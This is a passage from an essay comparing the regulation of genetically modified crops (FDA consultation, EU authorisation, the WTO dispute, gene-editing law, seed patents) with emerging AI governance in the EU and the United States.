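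Some of the FDA's own scientists had objected while the agency was writing the policy. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist, knew of studies in which inserting a gene had unexpectedly made a plant produce toxins. He complained that the industry had no data for its claim that such effects would not be a concern. Gerald Guest, who ran the FDA's centre for veterinary medicine, thought there was ample scientific reason to require tests and a government review of every GM food before sale. Three toxicologists wanted limited toxicology tests.

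These memos became public when a coalition that included scientists and religious leaders sued the FDA. The plaintiffs argued that a food cannot be "generally recognised" as safe if the regulator's own experts disagree about its safety. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala*, Kollar-Kotelly (2000) rejected this and every other claim. She held that comments from lower-level staff do not invalidate an agency's later decision. She also noted the FDA's reply that the plaintiffs had picked a few remarks from a 44,000-page record and that the final policy had addressed them. She declined to consider statements from outside scientists that the FDA did not have in 1992.

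The ruling settled whether the FDA had acted lawfully, but not whether Pribyl was right about the science. The evidence on the foods that companies went on to sell has mostly favoured the FDA, since the National Academies found no sign in 2016 that these foods were riskier than others. The memos cast more doubt on the government's candour than on the foods' safety, because Quayle had called special regulation unnecessary when several of the government's own specialists thought it was needed. Participants in the PABE discussion groups objected to this kind of denial.

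### Attempts to make notice compulsory

By 2001 the FDA had completed more than 45 consultations, and it believed that every developer of a GM food on the American market had taken part. Companies had their own reasons to do so. In *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods*, Cochran points out that a company that completes the process receives a credential stating it has met the "prevailing standard of care", which would presumably help if someone later sued it.

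The FDA held three public meetings in 1999 and then received more than 35,000 written comments, many from people who were still unhappy. According to the agency's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001), the comments contained no new scientific evidence against the foods on sale. But some people doubted that companies would keep consulting the FDA voluntarily, and some objected that the agency disclosed each consultation only after it was over.

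The FDA therefore proposed requiring companies to submit their data at least 120 days before selling a GM food. It also argued on scientific grounds that future foods were more likely to contain substances people had never eaten, because genetic engineers can take genes from almost any organism.

Just Food reported that the Biotechnology Industry Organization, a trade group, welcomed the proposal as a step towards maintaining consumer confidence. Monsanto had made much the same argument in 1986. CEI, a free-market think tank, objected that the FDA was abandoning its commitment to treat all new plant varieties equally. Even supporters told Eichenwald and colleagues that the rule would change little in practice, because companies already submitted everything it would require. The FDA never finalised the rule.

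In August 2026 the FDA proposed a broader version. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that companies would have to notify the FDA of any food substance they had declared GRAS on their own judgement. The FDA pointed to cases such as tara flour, in which it learned of a possible danger only after a product went on sale or people fell ill. Developers that had completed the voluntary consultation would be exempt, so the maize company could avoid the new notice by completing that consultation.

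A company could still sell the food while the FDA was reviewing its notice, so this would not be pre-market authorisation. The FDA accepts that it has no authority to require approval for GRAS substances. It says it would consider a failure to notify when choosing which foods to investigate, but it does not claim that the failure would make a food illegal. The public can comment until 9 December 2026.

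### The European route

In the EU the company would have to apply for authorisation under a regulation passed in 2003. The application would describe the inserted DNA, compare the maize with ordinary maize in field trials, and report tests of the new protein for toxicity and allergy. It would normally include a 90-day feeding study in rats. If the company wanted the maize to be grown in Europe as well as imported, it would also have to assess in detail how the crop would affect the environment.

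The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses the dossier through a panel of independent scientists. Like the FDA, it relies mainly on the company's data. Its target is six months, but time spent waiting for more information the panel has requested doesn't count, and assessments often take years. EFSA then publishes a scientific opinion, and the European Commission and the national governments decide whether to authorise the maize.

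EFSA's environmental assessment is broader than the USDA's because it covers the changes in farming that a crop would bring, including changes in herbicide use. EFSA can therefore consider resistant weeds, which fall outside a USDA petition. But very few crops have completed the process. Quemada counted eleven GM products that the EU had ever authorised for cultivation, including seven carnations.

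### Regulating the product or the method

Breeders can also make maize tolerate a herbicide without genetic engineering, by causing random mutations and selecting the plants that survive spraying. Farmers would spray this maize just as they would the GM kind, and weeds could evolve resistance just as fast. A law that regulates the product would therefore treat the two plants alike, while one that regulates the method could put the GM maize through years of review and let the other go straight to market.

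The EU mainly regulates the method, while the FDA mainly regulates the product. The USDA does some of each. It considers how a plant was made when deciding whether to examine it, then judges the plant itself.

In 2020 the USDA tried to base its regulation more on the plant itself and less on how it was made. Its new rule exempted GM plants that conventional breeding could also have produced. It also exempted any plant with the same combination of species, trait and biochemical mechanism as one the department had already judged to pose no plant-pest risk. Farm, food safety and environmental groups sued, and a federal judge struck down the whole rule in December 2024.

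The decision, *National Family Farm Coalition v. Vilsack* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), faulted the USDA's reasoning but did not require it to regulate the method. The USDA had defended the first exemption by arguing that conventionally bred plants carry acceptable risks, and had ignored a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study in its own files that called this assumption scientifically unjustified. In 2017 it had also argued that its rules would miss some GM plants that might become harmful weeds, but by 2020 it had dropped its plan to close that gap without saying why the problem no longer mattered. The judge rejected the challenge to the exemption for familiar traits because the USDA had acknowledged the contrary evidence and explained why thirty years of reviews led it to disagree.

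The older rules are now back in force. Congressional Research Service (2026) reported that the USDA expected to publish replacement rules in 2026. That May, the department asked the public whether it should keep distinguishing GM organisms from conventional ones at all, saying that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks.

The best argument for regulating the product is that a plant's risks depend on what it contains and how farmers use it. Supporters of regulating the method can best argue that it helps officials decide which plants to check first, because genetic engineers can add substances that a conventional breeder could not. Both sides in the lawsuit quoted the 2002 study, which found no new category of risk in genetic engineering but still found its use a reasonable trigger for an initial review.

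People disagree partly about what the technology is. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a report by the legal scholar Alta Charo on gene editing governance, observes that some people see gene editing as a continuation of traditional breeding, while others see it as a modern biotechnology that raises questions about whose interests it serves. A regulator that examines only the contents of a maize kernel does not consider those questions.

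### Whether review earned trust

Almost every company used the FDA's voluntary consultation, but there is little evidence that this earned trust, since most Americans ate GM food without thinking much about it. Many of the people who paid enough attention to write to the agency in 1999 were not reassured, though they wrote because they were more worried than the average shopper.

Their complaint was still reasonable. The companies had cooperated so far, but that didn't guarantee cooperation from the next company or on the next product. Requiring companies to notify the FDA might have changed very little about the information it received, while giving people a better reason to rely on the system.

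Several people involved in the dispute thought the 1992 policy badly harmed the industry. Jeremy Rifkin, a leading opponent of biotechnology, called it the turning point and told Eichenwald and colleagues that tests and labels would have made it harder to mobilise people. In late 1998, campaign groups told hundreds of charitable foundations that the government was letting companies regulate themselves, and then raised several million dollars. Will Carpenter, who had led Monsanto's biotechnology strategy until 1991, said the company lost "the battle for the public trust".

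These recollections come from people with a stake in the story. Carpenter was defending a strategy that his successors had abandoned. Rifkin had campaigned against biotechnology for more than a decade by 1992 and would surely have continued under stricter rules. The fundraising is firmer evidence because it shows that campaigners persuaded donors by pointing to weak regulation, though it does not show how many shoppers this argument persuaded.

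Visible precautions can also frighten people. In 1987 the EPA allowed a company to spray strawberry and potato plants in California with engineered bacteria meant to protect them from frost. Regulations required the scientists to wear protective suits and respirators. Steven Lindow, who had helped develop the bacteria, found the scene surreal. Photographs of the scientists in this gear spread around the world and caused widespread alarm.

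Strict European review could not have prevented the rejection of 1998 and 1999, because the EU passed its current law only in 2003, largely in response to that rejection. Even after 2003, EFSA could tell people whether the maize was likely to harm them, but it could not answer the PABE participants' questions about who needed it and who would hold the company to account. Few GM foods reach European shoppers, so they have also had little chance to learn from experience whether EFSA's judgements are sound.

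### Testing AI models before release

American oversight of frontier AI resembles the FDA's voluntary consultation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models before release, but no general law requires developers to allow such testing. Even if every leading developer took part, the public would have the same difficulty as the people who wrote to the FDA. Past cooperation would not guarantee that a company under pressure from a rival would cooperate next time.

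The EU has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. But developers can release a model without the Commission's approval. In this respect, the EU regulates AI more lightly than genetically modified maize, and its AI law is closer to the FDA's approach, in which the company makes the first judgement and officials can step in later.

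The EU's AI law also uses the method of production as a trigger. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it. This trigger has the same strength and weakness as the one for GM crops. Officials can apply it before they know what a model can do, but it may miss a dangerous model that took fewer operations to train.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed tougher American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November 2026. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The power to block training is more like the USDA's control of field trials than the FDA's consultation,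 because it applies while a company is still developing the product. An AI model can do harm at that stage too, if its developer uses it internally or connects it to outside systems.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The charge is that a leading company is asking for rules that serve its own interests, for instance by imposing costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Monsanto's history gives the charge some support. Henry Miller, who had handled biotechnology at the FDA, told Eichenwald and colleagues that government agencies had done exactly what big agribusiness asked.

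Monsanto got regulation when it wanted it, and later got less when it wanted less. If a company's support for a rule proves regulatory capture, so does its opposition to one, so alleging capture is no help in deciding whether to have the rule. It is more useful to ask what Amodei's rules would stop Anthropic from doing, and whether a smaller developer could comply with them. Monsanto's reversal also suggests that a company's support for oversight may last only as long as its current managers do, which is a reason to put the commitments into law while the company still favours them.

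Substantial equivalence would be harder to apply to AI. A developer might argue that a new model needs little testing because it closely resembles the previous one. Ordinary maize is a good standard of comparison because people have eaten it for thousands of years, but the previous AI model may have been in use for only a few months. Even if tests showed only a small difference between the two models, the new one could have a new and dangerous ability.

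### Copying Australia's gene regulator

In *Australia has led the way regulating gene technology for over 20 years*, Powles and Yusoff propose that Australia regulate AI as it regulates genetic modification. They were responding to a government plan that would impose "mandatory guardrails" on high-risk AI but let developers decide whether their own systems were high risk. American food companies make a similar judgement when they declare their own ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS).

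Australia set up its Office of the Gene Technology Regulator in 2001. The office exists only to protect people and the environment from the risks of gene technology, whereas the USDA also promotes American farming. The glyphosate-tolerant maize would need the Australian office's approval. One committee advises the regulator on technical matters and another on ethics and community views. The regulator also consults the public before any release into the environment. Powles and Yusoff argue that this structure keeps risk assessment free of political influence and corporate lobbying.

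One objection is that people use AI in too many ways for one office to approve each use. Powles and Yusoff reply that biologists also use gene technology widely, and that the regulator copes by classing some work as exempt or low risk. Their reply is persuasive for frontier models, because only a few companies train them and an office could license each new model without approving every use. It is less persuasive for the many products that other companies build on those models.

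The Australian system also leaves more to the regulated institutions than the comparison suggests. More than 200 research and commercial institutions work with gene technology under biosafety committees that help manage their day-to-day risks. Powles and Yusoff criticise AI proposals for leaving risk management to developers. The difference in Australia is that an independent regulator oversees the committees and can refuse permission.

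They describe the regulator as a success but offer no evidence that it raised public trust. They also mention that more than 60% of the population still worries about gene technology. This does not show that the regulator failed, since the figure might have been higher without it, and people may worry about a technology while trusting its regulator. But a government that copied the model mainly to make people comfortable with AI might well be disappointed.

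The better reason to copy Australia's approach is that an independent office can refuse an unsafe release. To do that for AI, the office would need specialists who understand the models and do not depend on the developers. Australia can find many of its gene technology experts in universities, but the people who know most about frontier AI models work for the companies that build them. A new AI regulator would have to recruit from those companies or train its own staff, and would probably need to pay much more than a government office usually does.

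## Who makes the final decision when governments disagree

Even if EFSA finds the glyphosate-tolerant maize as safe as ordinary maize, the company cannot sell it in the EU until the European Commission (the EU's executive) and the governments of the 27 member states make their decision. Those governments have long disagreed about GM crops, so the rules for breaking a deadlock have usually settled the outcome.

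### The vote after a safety opinion

The Commission has three months from EFSA's opinion to draft a decision. Officials from the member states then vote on the draft in a committee. Approving or rejecting it takes a qualified majority: at least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstentions don't count toward either majority.

In a hypothetical vote, sixteen governments oppose the maize, seven support it and four abstain. The opponents pass the 55% test, but most are small or medium-sized countries, and together they have only 48% of the population, so they fail the 65% test. The supporters have 28% of the population and fail both tests. The Commission can then take the draft to an appeal committee, where the same governments vote under the same thresholds. If no government changes its vote, the Commission may approve the maize, even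 though more than twice as many governments opposed it as supported it.

Until 2011, the rules obliged the Commission to adopt its draft when governments deadlocked. It can now legally decline to do so, but GM food law still requires it to decide every application, and it would struggle to defend refusing a crop that EFSA had found safe. In a 2015 review, the Commission acknowledged that it had made every approval of GM food and feed under the 2003 law without the support of a qualified majority of member states.

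Opponents could complain that the Commission had approved GM crops even though their own government, and often most others, had voted against doing so. Jean-Claude Juncker made the same complaint in 2014, shortly before he became the Commission's president, saying it was not right that the law forced the Commission to authorise GM products against a clear majority of governments.

Supporters felt overruled too, because a crop could receive a favourable safety opinion and still not be approved for cultivation. The seed company Pioneer applied in 2001 to have its insect-resistant maize 1507 grown in Europe. It still had no decision in 2013, when an EU court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers voted in February 2014, 19 of the 28 governments opposed the maize and only five supported it. The opponents lacked a qualified majority under the weighted votes then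 in use, so the Commission could have approved the crop, but it did not.

The procedure also made it easy for governments to avoid blame. A minister could vote against GM animal feed to please voters at home, knowing that the Commission would probably approve it and farmers would still get it. No survey isolates the effect on public trust, and few Europeans knew what an appeal committee was. But under this system, the PABE participants' questions about who was responsible had no clear answer.

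### The halt in approvals

The EU approved its last GM crops under the old rules in October 1998. The halt that followed was never made law. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would prevent new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and on tracing GM ingredients. Their countries held 30 of the 87 weighted votes, which left at most 57 for the other side, short of the 62 then required for a qualified majority.

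The Commission could have used the deadlock procedure to approve crops, but for several years it did not. Companies had no decision to challenge because no institution had formally halted approvals. Some governments also banned crops that the EU had approved, under a clause that allowed a temporary ban if new evidence pointed to a risk.

The EU passed the stricter rules in 2001 and 2003. In May 2004 the Commission approved imports of an insect-resistant sweetcorn called Bt11, after ministers had again failed to agree. A minority of governments had started the halt, and this decision ended it without a qualified majority.

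### The case at the World Trade Organization

The United States, Canada and Argentina, all large exporters of GM crops, complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in May 2003. WTO members may restrict imports to protect health, but they must base the restrictions on a scientific risk assessment and must not delay approvals unduly.

The WTO panel reported in September 2006 that a general halt had been in effect from June 1999 until at least August 2003, when the panel was set up, and that it had caused undue delay. The EU had denied that the halt existed. The panel also found undue delay in 24 of the 27 individual applications it examined. It ruled against nine national bans in six countries because the EU's own scientific committees had reviewed those crops and the governments had no risk assessment that justified a ban.

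The panel ruled against the EU over its delays and the national bans, but left its approval system standing because it did not question the EU's right to require authorisation before sale. It did not decide whether GM crops were safe, or whether they were equivalent to conventional ones under trade law. It also declined to say whether the precautionary principle, which allows protective action before scientists have established harm, was a general principle of international law.

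The EU did not appeal and settled with Canada in 2009 and Argentina in 2010. The ruling gave the Commission a reason to keep approvals moving but gave European governments no new reason to vote for them. It may also have strengthened the suspicion that foreign governments and companies were forcing GM food on Europe, though I know of no survey that tested this.

### Letting countries ban GM crops

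In 2015 the EU changed its law to let member states ban growing GM crops that the EU had approved. A government can first ask the company, through the Commission, to leave its territory out of the authorisation. If the company refuses, the government can impose a ban for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, but those reasons may not contradict EFSA's risk assessment.

By the October 2015 deadline for crops already approved or awaiting approval, 17 countries and four regions had opted out for all of their territory. The regions were Wallonia in Belgium, and Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom. The companies did not contest the requests.

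Before the opt-out, a government that disliked GM farming had to claim new evidence of danger, and the WTO panel had found such claims inadequate. Afterwards, it could say openly that it wanted a different kind of agriculture. France could ban GM cultivation while Spanish farmers went on growing insect-resistant maize, so the opt-out brought decisions on cultivation closer to what each country wanted.

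The opt-out covered only planting, so it did not settle the conflict over imports. European farmers feed their animals tens of millions of tonnes of imported soya a year, most of it GM. The Commission proposed a similar opt-out for GM food and feed in 2015, but the European Parliament rejected it by 577 votes to 75. Critics doubted that a country could ban a product from its shops while goods crossed its borders freely.

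Votes at EU level did not become easier after the opt-out was introduced. A government that had opted out of growing a crop could still have voted to let other countries plant it. Yet in 2017 the member states again failed to reach a qualified majority on three insect-resistant maizes, including Pioneer's 1507. The opt-out gave governments a legitimate way to refuse GM farming at home, but they still disagreed about what the EU as a whole should allow.

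### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing reopened the dispute. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer methods of mutation fell under the GM law. A 2021 Commission study concluded that this law was unsuitable for many of these plants, partly because laboratories cannot always tell an edited plant from a conventionally bred one, which makes the law hard to enforce.

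The Commission proposed a separate law in July 2023. Parliament backed the idea in February 2024 by 307 votes to 263, with 41 abstentions, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Crop gene editing greenlighted by European Parliament* (2024). Parliament also wanted labels on all the products and a ban on patents. Negotiators for Parliament and the national governments reached a deal in December 2025, and the regulation became law on 17 June 2026.

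It covers gene-edited plants made with what EU law calls new genomic techniques (NGTs). The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) sets out the two categories, whose main terms are:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plants covered | Those that nature or conventional breeding could also have produced | All other NGT plants |
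| Check before release | Officials confirm that the plant meets the criteria | Full authorisation after a risk assessment |
| National bans on growing | Not available | Available |
| Labels | Seed only | Seed and food |
| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

The Council of the EU's *Position of the Council at first reading* (2026), which Parliament approved, sets out the exact criteria for category 1 plants. Breeders may delete any amount of DNA, but each stretch they insert or replace by targeted mutation can be at most 20 nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) long. They may make at most three such changes in any sequence that codes for a protein. Longer insertions must come from the crop's own breeding pool and must not interrupt one of its genes, unless the resulting combination already exists in that pool. The total may not exceed 20 changes for each set of chromosomes, so bread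 wheat, which has six sets, could have up to 120.

A plant that tolerates herbicides or produces a known insecticide falls in category 2, however small the genetic change. Nearly all existing GM crops have one or both of these traits. A breeder who made the glyphosate-tolerant maize by editing a few letters of its own DNA would therefore still need full authorisation. The Council of the EU's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) attributes the exclusion of herbicide tolerance to Parliament. The law acknowledges that conventionally bred herbicide-tolerant plants can cause the same weed problems, but it does not cover those plants.

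### Who decides under the new law

For category 1 plants, the law removes the deadlock by taking away governments' power to block a decision. A breeder who wants to run a field trial applies to one national authority, which has 30 working days to check the plant against the criteria. The Commission and other governments then have 20 days to object, with reasons. If nobody objects, the authority's decision applies across the EU, and the breeder can later sell the plant without another check. The process takes about eleven weeks, while GM crops have waited years.

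If someone objects, or if the breeder applies just before going to market, the Commission decides after hearing from EFSA. The Commission must also consult a committee of national officials, but it can adopt its decision even if they all vote against it. The law's justification is that officials are only confirming a technical fact about the plant's DNA, not judging a risk.

That is reasonable if the criteria identify plants that pose no more risk than conventional ones. If they do not, governments have given up their votes and their right to ban cultivation based on a count of DNA changes. They keep emergency powers under general food and seed law, but these require evidence of danger, which the 2015 opt-out did not require.

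Patents remained the other main dispute. A company seeking category 1 status must list the patents it knows of on the plant. If it owns them, it must also state whether it is willing to license them on fair terms. Officials will publish these statements without checking them. A code of conduct for patent owners will be voluntary. The Commission must study the effects of patents one year after NGT products reach the market and, where appropriate, propose new laws if breeders or farmers face serious barriers.

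### Supporters and critics

Jessica Polfjärd, the Swedish member who steered the law through Parliament, argued that farmers need these methods to breed crops that withstand a changing climate and require fewer pesticides. Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the plants on sale or in advanced development outside the EU. Unlike the first GM crops, low-gluten wheat offers something a shopper might want. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, reports in *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) that 30 European farming and food organisations welcomed the law.

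Friends of the Earth Europe called the vote "a dark day for European citizens". In a statement published as EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), the group complains that the law exempts the plants from every safety check, traceability rule and label, and that nobody will be held responsible for any harm. This goes too far, because seed bags will carry the mark "NGT-1" and an identification number, a public database will list each plant, and the EU's general rules on environmental liability will still apply. But the group is right that shoppers will have no way to tell whether a breeder edited the wheat in a loaf of bread.

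Robinson and Antoniou (2026) argue in *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* that the criteria do not on their own show that a plant could have arisen naturally. A related worry about risk is that one small change can disable an important gene, while twenty others may do nothing noticeable. Supporters can answer that conventional breeders also disable genes, often by causing random mutations that nobody counts.

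Some members of the European Parliament objected to the loss of information. In their amendments (European Parliament, 2026), they wrote that labelling was "still extremely popular among EU citizens" and that patented plants could spread without proper tracing. Arche Noah, a group that campaigns for seed diversity, called the result a missed opportunity to stop seed patents from expanding (*NGT vote*, 2026).

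The voting rules favoured the negotiated text. At this stage an amendment needed 361 votes, a majority of all 720 members, regardless of how many attended. Inf'OGM, a French site critical of GM crops, reports that Parliament dealt with the amendments in barely 15 minutes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* shows that at least one amendment would have failed even without the 361-vote threshold, because it lost by 269 votes to 357.

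The law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. Until then the old GM rules cover these plants. The European Commission still has to decide what evidence a breeder must submit. It asked the public for comments in September and scheduled a conference on the new rules for 3 December.

### Loosening rules after decades of distrust

The NGT law shows that European governments can agree to loosen biotechnology rules, since it won the kind of qualified majority that GM crop approvals have lacked. But the agreement came eight years after the court ruling, and it covers only plants without genes from unrelated species. Europe has not reversed its decision on the crops that people rejected in the 1990s. In *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) list among the law's limits the excluded traits, the ban in organic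 farming, and the lack of a similar route for edited animals and microbes.

England loosened its rules earlier, and rules now differ across the United Kingdom. According to Defra's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), farmers may not grow England's "precision bred" plants in Scotland or Wales, but shops there may sell them. In Northern Ireland, which follows some EU rules, nobody may grow or sell them. Scotland and Wales are in the same position as an EU country that bans GM maize but imports GM feed.

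No plant has yet gone on sale under the EU law, so it is not yet known whether the law will earn trust. An elected parliament and a qualified majority of governments passed it, which gives it a better claim to legitimacy than a Commission decision after a deadlock. Its weak point is that it does not require a label on edited food. Labels do not guarantee acceptance, as the British tomato paste showed. But if there is a scare, people who learn that they have been eating unlabelled edited food will have a grievance against the lawmakers as well.

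### Delays to the EU's AI rules

The EU has also loosened its rules on AI, before some of the most important ones had taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and amends the EU's 2024 AI Act. Its main change is to delay requirements such as documentation and monitoring for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Cobalt, the rules for AI used in areas such as recruitment, credit checks, education and policing will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027.

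The official reason for the delay is that the technical standards and guidance companies need to show compliance are not ready. But systems already on the market when the new dates arrive will have to comply only if their design later changes substantially, so a company that starts selling a system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may never have to meet the requirements.

In 1999, five governments held back approvals of GM products until the EU had written better rules. In 2026, the EU instead delayed its AI rules while companies went on selling AI products. Both gave unfinished rules as the reason. The burden of waiting fell on seed companies and exporters in 1999, but in 2026 it falls on people whom an AI system might wrongly reject for a job or a loan.

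The delay does not cover the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. The Commission had proposed dropping the rule that a company must register a system in an EU database if the system falls in one of the listed areas but the company decides it is not high-risk. Lawmakers kept the rule, according to Lewis Silkin, another law firm. Without it, outsiders would have had less chance to notice when a company had underestimated its system's risk.

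The amendments also give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national regulator worried about a frontier developer's chatbot will usually have to rely on the Office to act. This avoids conflicting judgements from 27 countries, and the Office may find it easier to hire specialists than a small country would. But the AI Act has no equivalent of the 2015 opt-out for governments that disagree.

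### State AI laws and federal pre-emption

In the United States, states have acted first. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and set to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

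The dispute is over pre-emption, in which a higher level of government overrides the laws of a lower one. Congress pre-empted Vermont's GM labelling law in 2016. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. EPIC, a privacy group, has contested every federal attempt at pre-emption since that order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treats a court fight over Colorado's AI law as the test case.

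Congress could override state AI laws but has not agreed to do so. A 2025 budget bill would have banned states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the ban. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would suspend state laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the suspension as covering laws on AI development, which would presumably include SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

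In exchange, the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive federal law by late October. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the November midterm elections, though the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

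A deadlock leaves the decision to whoever holds power by default. In Europe, the Commission decides on a GM crop when national governments cannot agree. In the United States, state AI laws stand unless Congress can agree on a federal one, so a developer that dislikes the state laws has a reason to seek a federal bill, while a state that likes its own law can wait.

California is a poor comparison for a European country that bans GM maize. The EU's 2015 law gave power to member states, whereas pre-emption would take it away from American states. A planting ban also works mostly within a country's borders, so Austria's ban leaves a Spanish farmer free to plant GM maize. An AI developer, however, trains a model once and then sells access to it everywhere, so it will probably follow California's safety rules for all its customers. People in Texas then live with a law that their own legislature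 did not pass.

A state also could not protect itself by opting out. If New York banned a dangerous model, someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a New York hospital's computers. The European arrangement suits choices about what kind of farming a country wants, and an American equivalent might suit choices about AI in a state's own schools or police forces. A single national rule makes more sense for training and testing frontier models, provided it is at least as strong as the state rules it replaces. A bill that suspended SB 53 without imposing comparable duties would leave Californians with less protection and no way to restore it through state law.

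## Patents, contracts and the power of a few companies

Once regulators have cleared the glyphosate-tolerant maize, the company that owns it decides what farmers may do with the seed, which other seed firms may use the trait and how much they pay. Many opponents of GM crops objected to this private power as much as to any danger in the food, and they had good grounds, especially where farmers were concerned. But the record only partly supports the common claim that corporate control caused the public's distrust.

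### How companies gained control of seed

Seed is awkward to sell because a farmer can keep part of the harvest and plant it the next year. Before 1970, public institutions did most American crop breeding and private firms mainly multiplied and distributed the seed, as Fuglie and MacDonald explain in *Expanded Intellectual Property Protections for Crop Seeds Increase Innovation and Market Power* (2023). Maize was the exception because almost all American maize is hybrid. Hybrid seed does not breed true, so farmers who want to keep up their yields buy it again each season.

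Lawmakers and courts then gave breeders of other crops similar control. Under a 1970 act, a breeder could register a new variety and stop others from selling it, but farmers could still save seed for their own fields and rival breeders could breed from it. Patents have neither exemption. The Supreme Court allowed patents on biotechnology in 1980, a 1985 decision extended them to GM traits in crops, and in 2001 the Court confirmed that companies could patent whole plant varieties.

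Besides holding patents, Monsanto required farmers who bought its glyphosate-tolerant Roundup Ready soybeans to agree by contract to plant them for one season only and not to save any of the harvest for seed. It filed about 144 infringement suits between 1997 and April 2010. Seed contracts also limited what scientists could do with the seed.

### Bowman v. Monsanto

Vernon Bowman, an Indiana soybean farmer, seemed to have found a way around the contract. Each year he bought Roundup Ready seed for his main crop and followed the contract's terms. He didn't want to pay Monsanto's premium for a riskier second crop late in the season, so he bought cheap soybeans from a grain elevator, a business that collects farmers' harvests and sells them for food and feed. Most local farmers grew Roundup Ready, so he expected many of these beans to tolerate glyphosate. He planted them, sprayed the field with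 glyphosate and saved seed from the plants that survived. He had harvested eight crops this way when Monsanto sued, and a court awarded the company $84,456.

Bowman relied on patent exhaustion, the doctrine that a patent holder loses control of an item after an authorised sale. Someone who buys a patented machine may use or resell it without asking the inventor. Local farmers had lawfully sold the beans to the elevator, so Bowman argued that Monsanto no longer controlled them.

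The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Bowman in 2013. In her opinion (reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency), Justice Elena Kagan accepted that he could eat the beans he bought, resell them or feed them to his animals. But patent exhaustion applies only to the particular item sold, and a farmer who grows soybeans from soybeans is making new copies. Kagan reasoned that if buyers could copy the seeds freely, Monsanto would be paid for the first ones and then have to compete with its own customers.

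Bowman also argued that planting is the normal use of a seed, and that the beans had copied themselves. Kagan called the second argument the "blame-the-bean defense" and rejected it because Bowman had chosen when to plant, killed the plants that lacked the trait and saved the rest. But she kept the ruling narrow and left open what should happen if a product copies itself outside the buyer's control, or if copying is a necessary step in using it for something else.

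Kagan's reasoning is hard to fault as patent law, but the case shows why people disliked the arrangement. Bowman had signed no licence for the elevator beans, but he still needed Monsanto's permission to grow a crop from them.

### Fewer seed companies and higher prices

Companies with promising GM traits bought or merged with companies that had good seed varieties and sales networks. In 2015 six firms dominated the world market for seeds and farm chemicals. Then Dow and DuPont merged their farm businesses into Corteva. ChemChina, a Chinese state company, bought Syngenta, and Bayer bought Monsanto. Competition authorities approved the mergers on condition that the companies sell some businesses. Bayer, for example, had to sell seed and trait operations to BASF.

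Fuglie and MacDonald report that Bayer and Corteva supplied the seed for 72% of American maize land and 66% of soybean land in 2018–20. The top five companies had 59.5% of maize seed sales in 2000–03, according to Seed World's *USDA Details Market Shares of Biggest Seed Industry Players*, and by 2018–20 the top four had 83.9%. Investigate Midwest, a news outlet that covers agribusiness, cites USDA research showing that Bayer and Corteva own just under 80% of patents on GM crops.

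Between 1990 and 2020, seed prices rose 463% for the crops that American farmers grow mainly from GM seed, while the prices farmers received for their produce rose 56%. Fuglie and MacDonald attribute the increase partly to market power and partly to better seed. The largest companies also increased their research spending from less than $2 billion in 1990 to more than $7 billion in 2014. Farmers kept buying the seed, so most presumably found it worth the price, but a farmer with two main suppliers may still resent the terms.

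### Sterile seed

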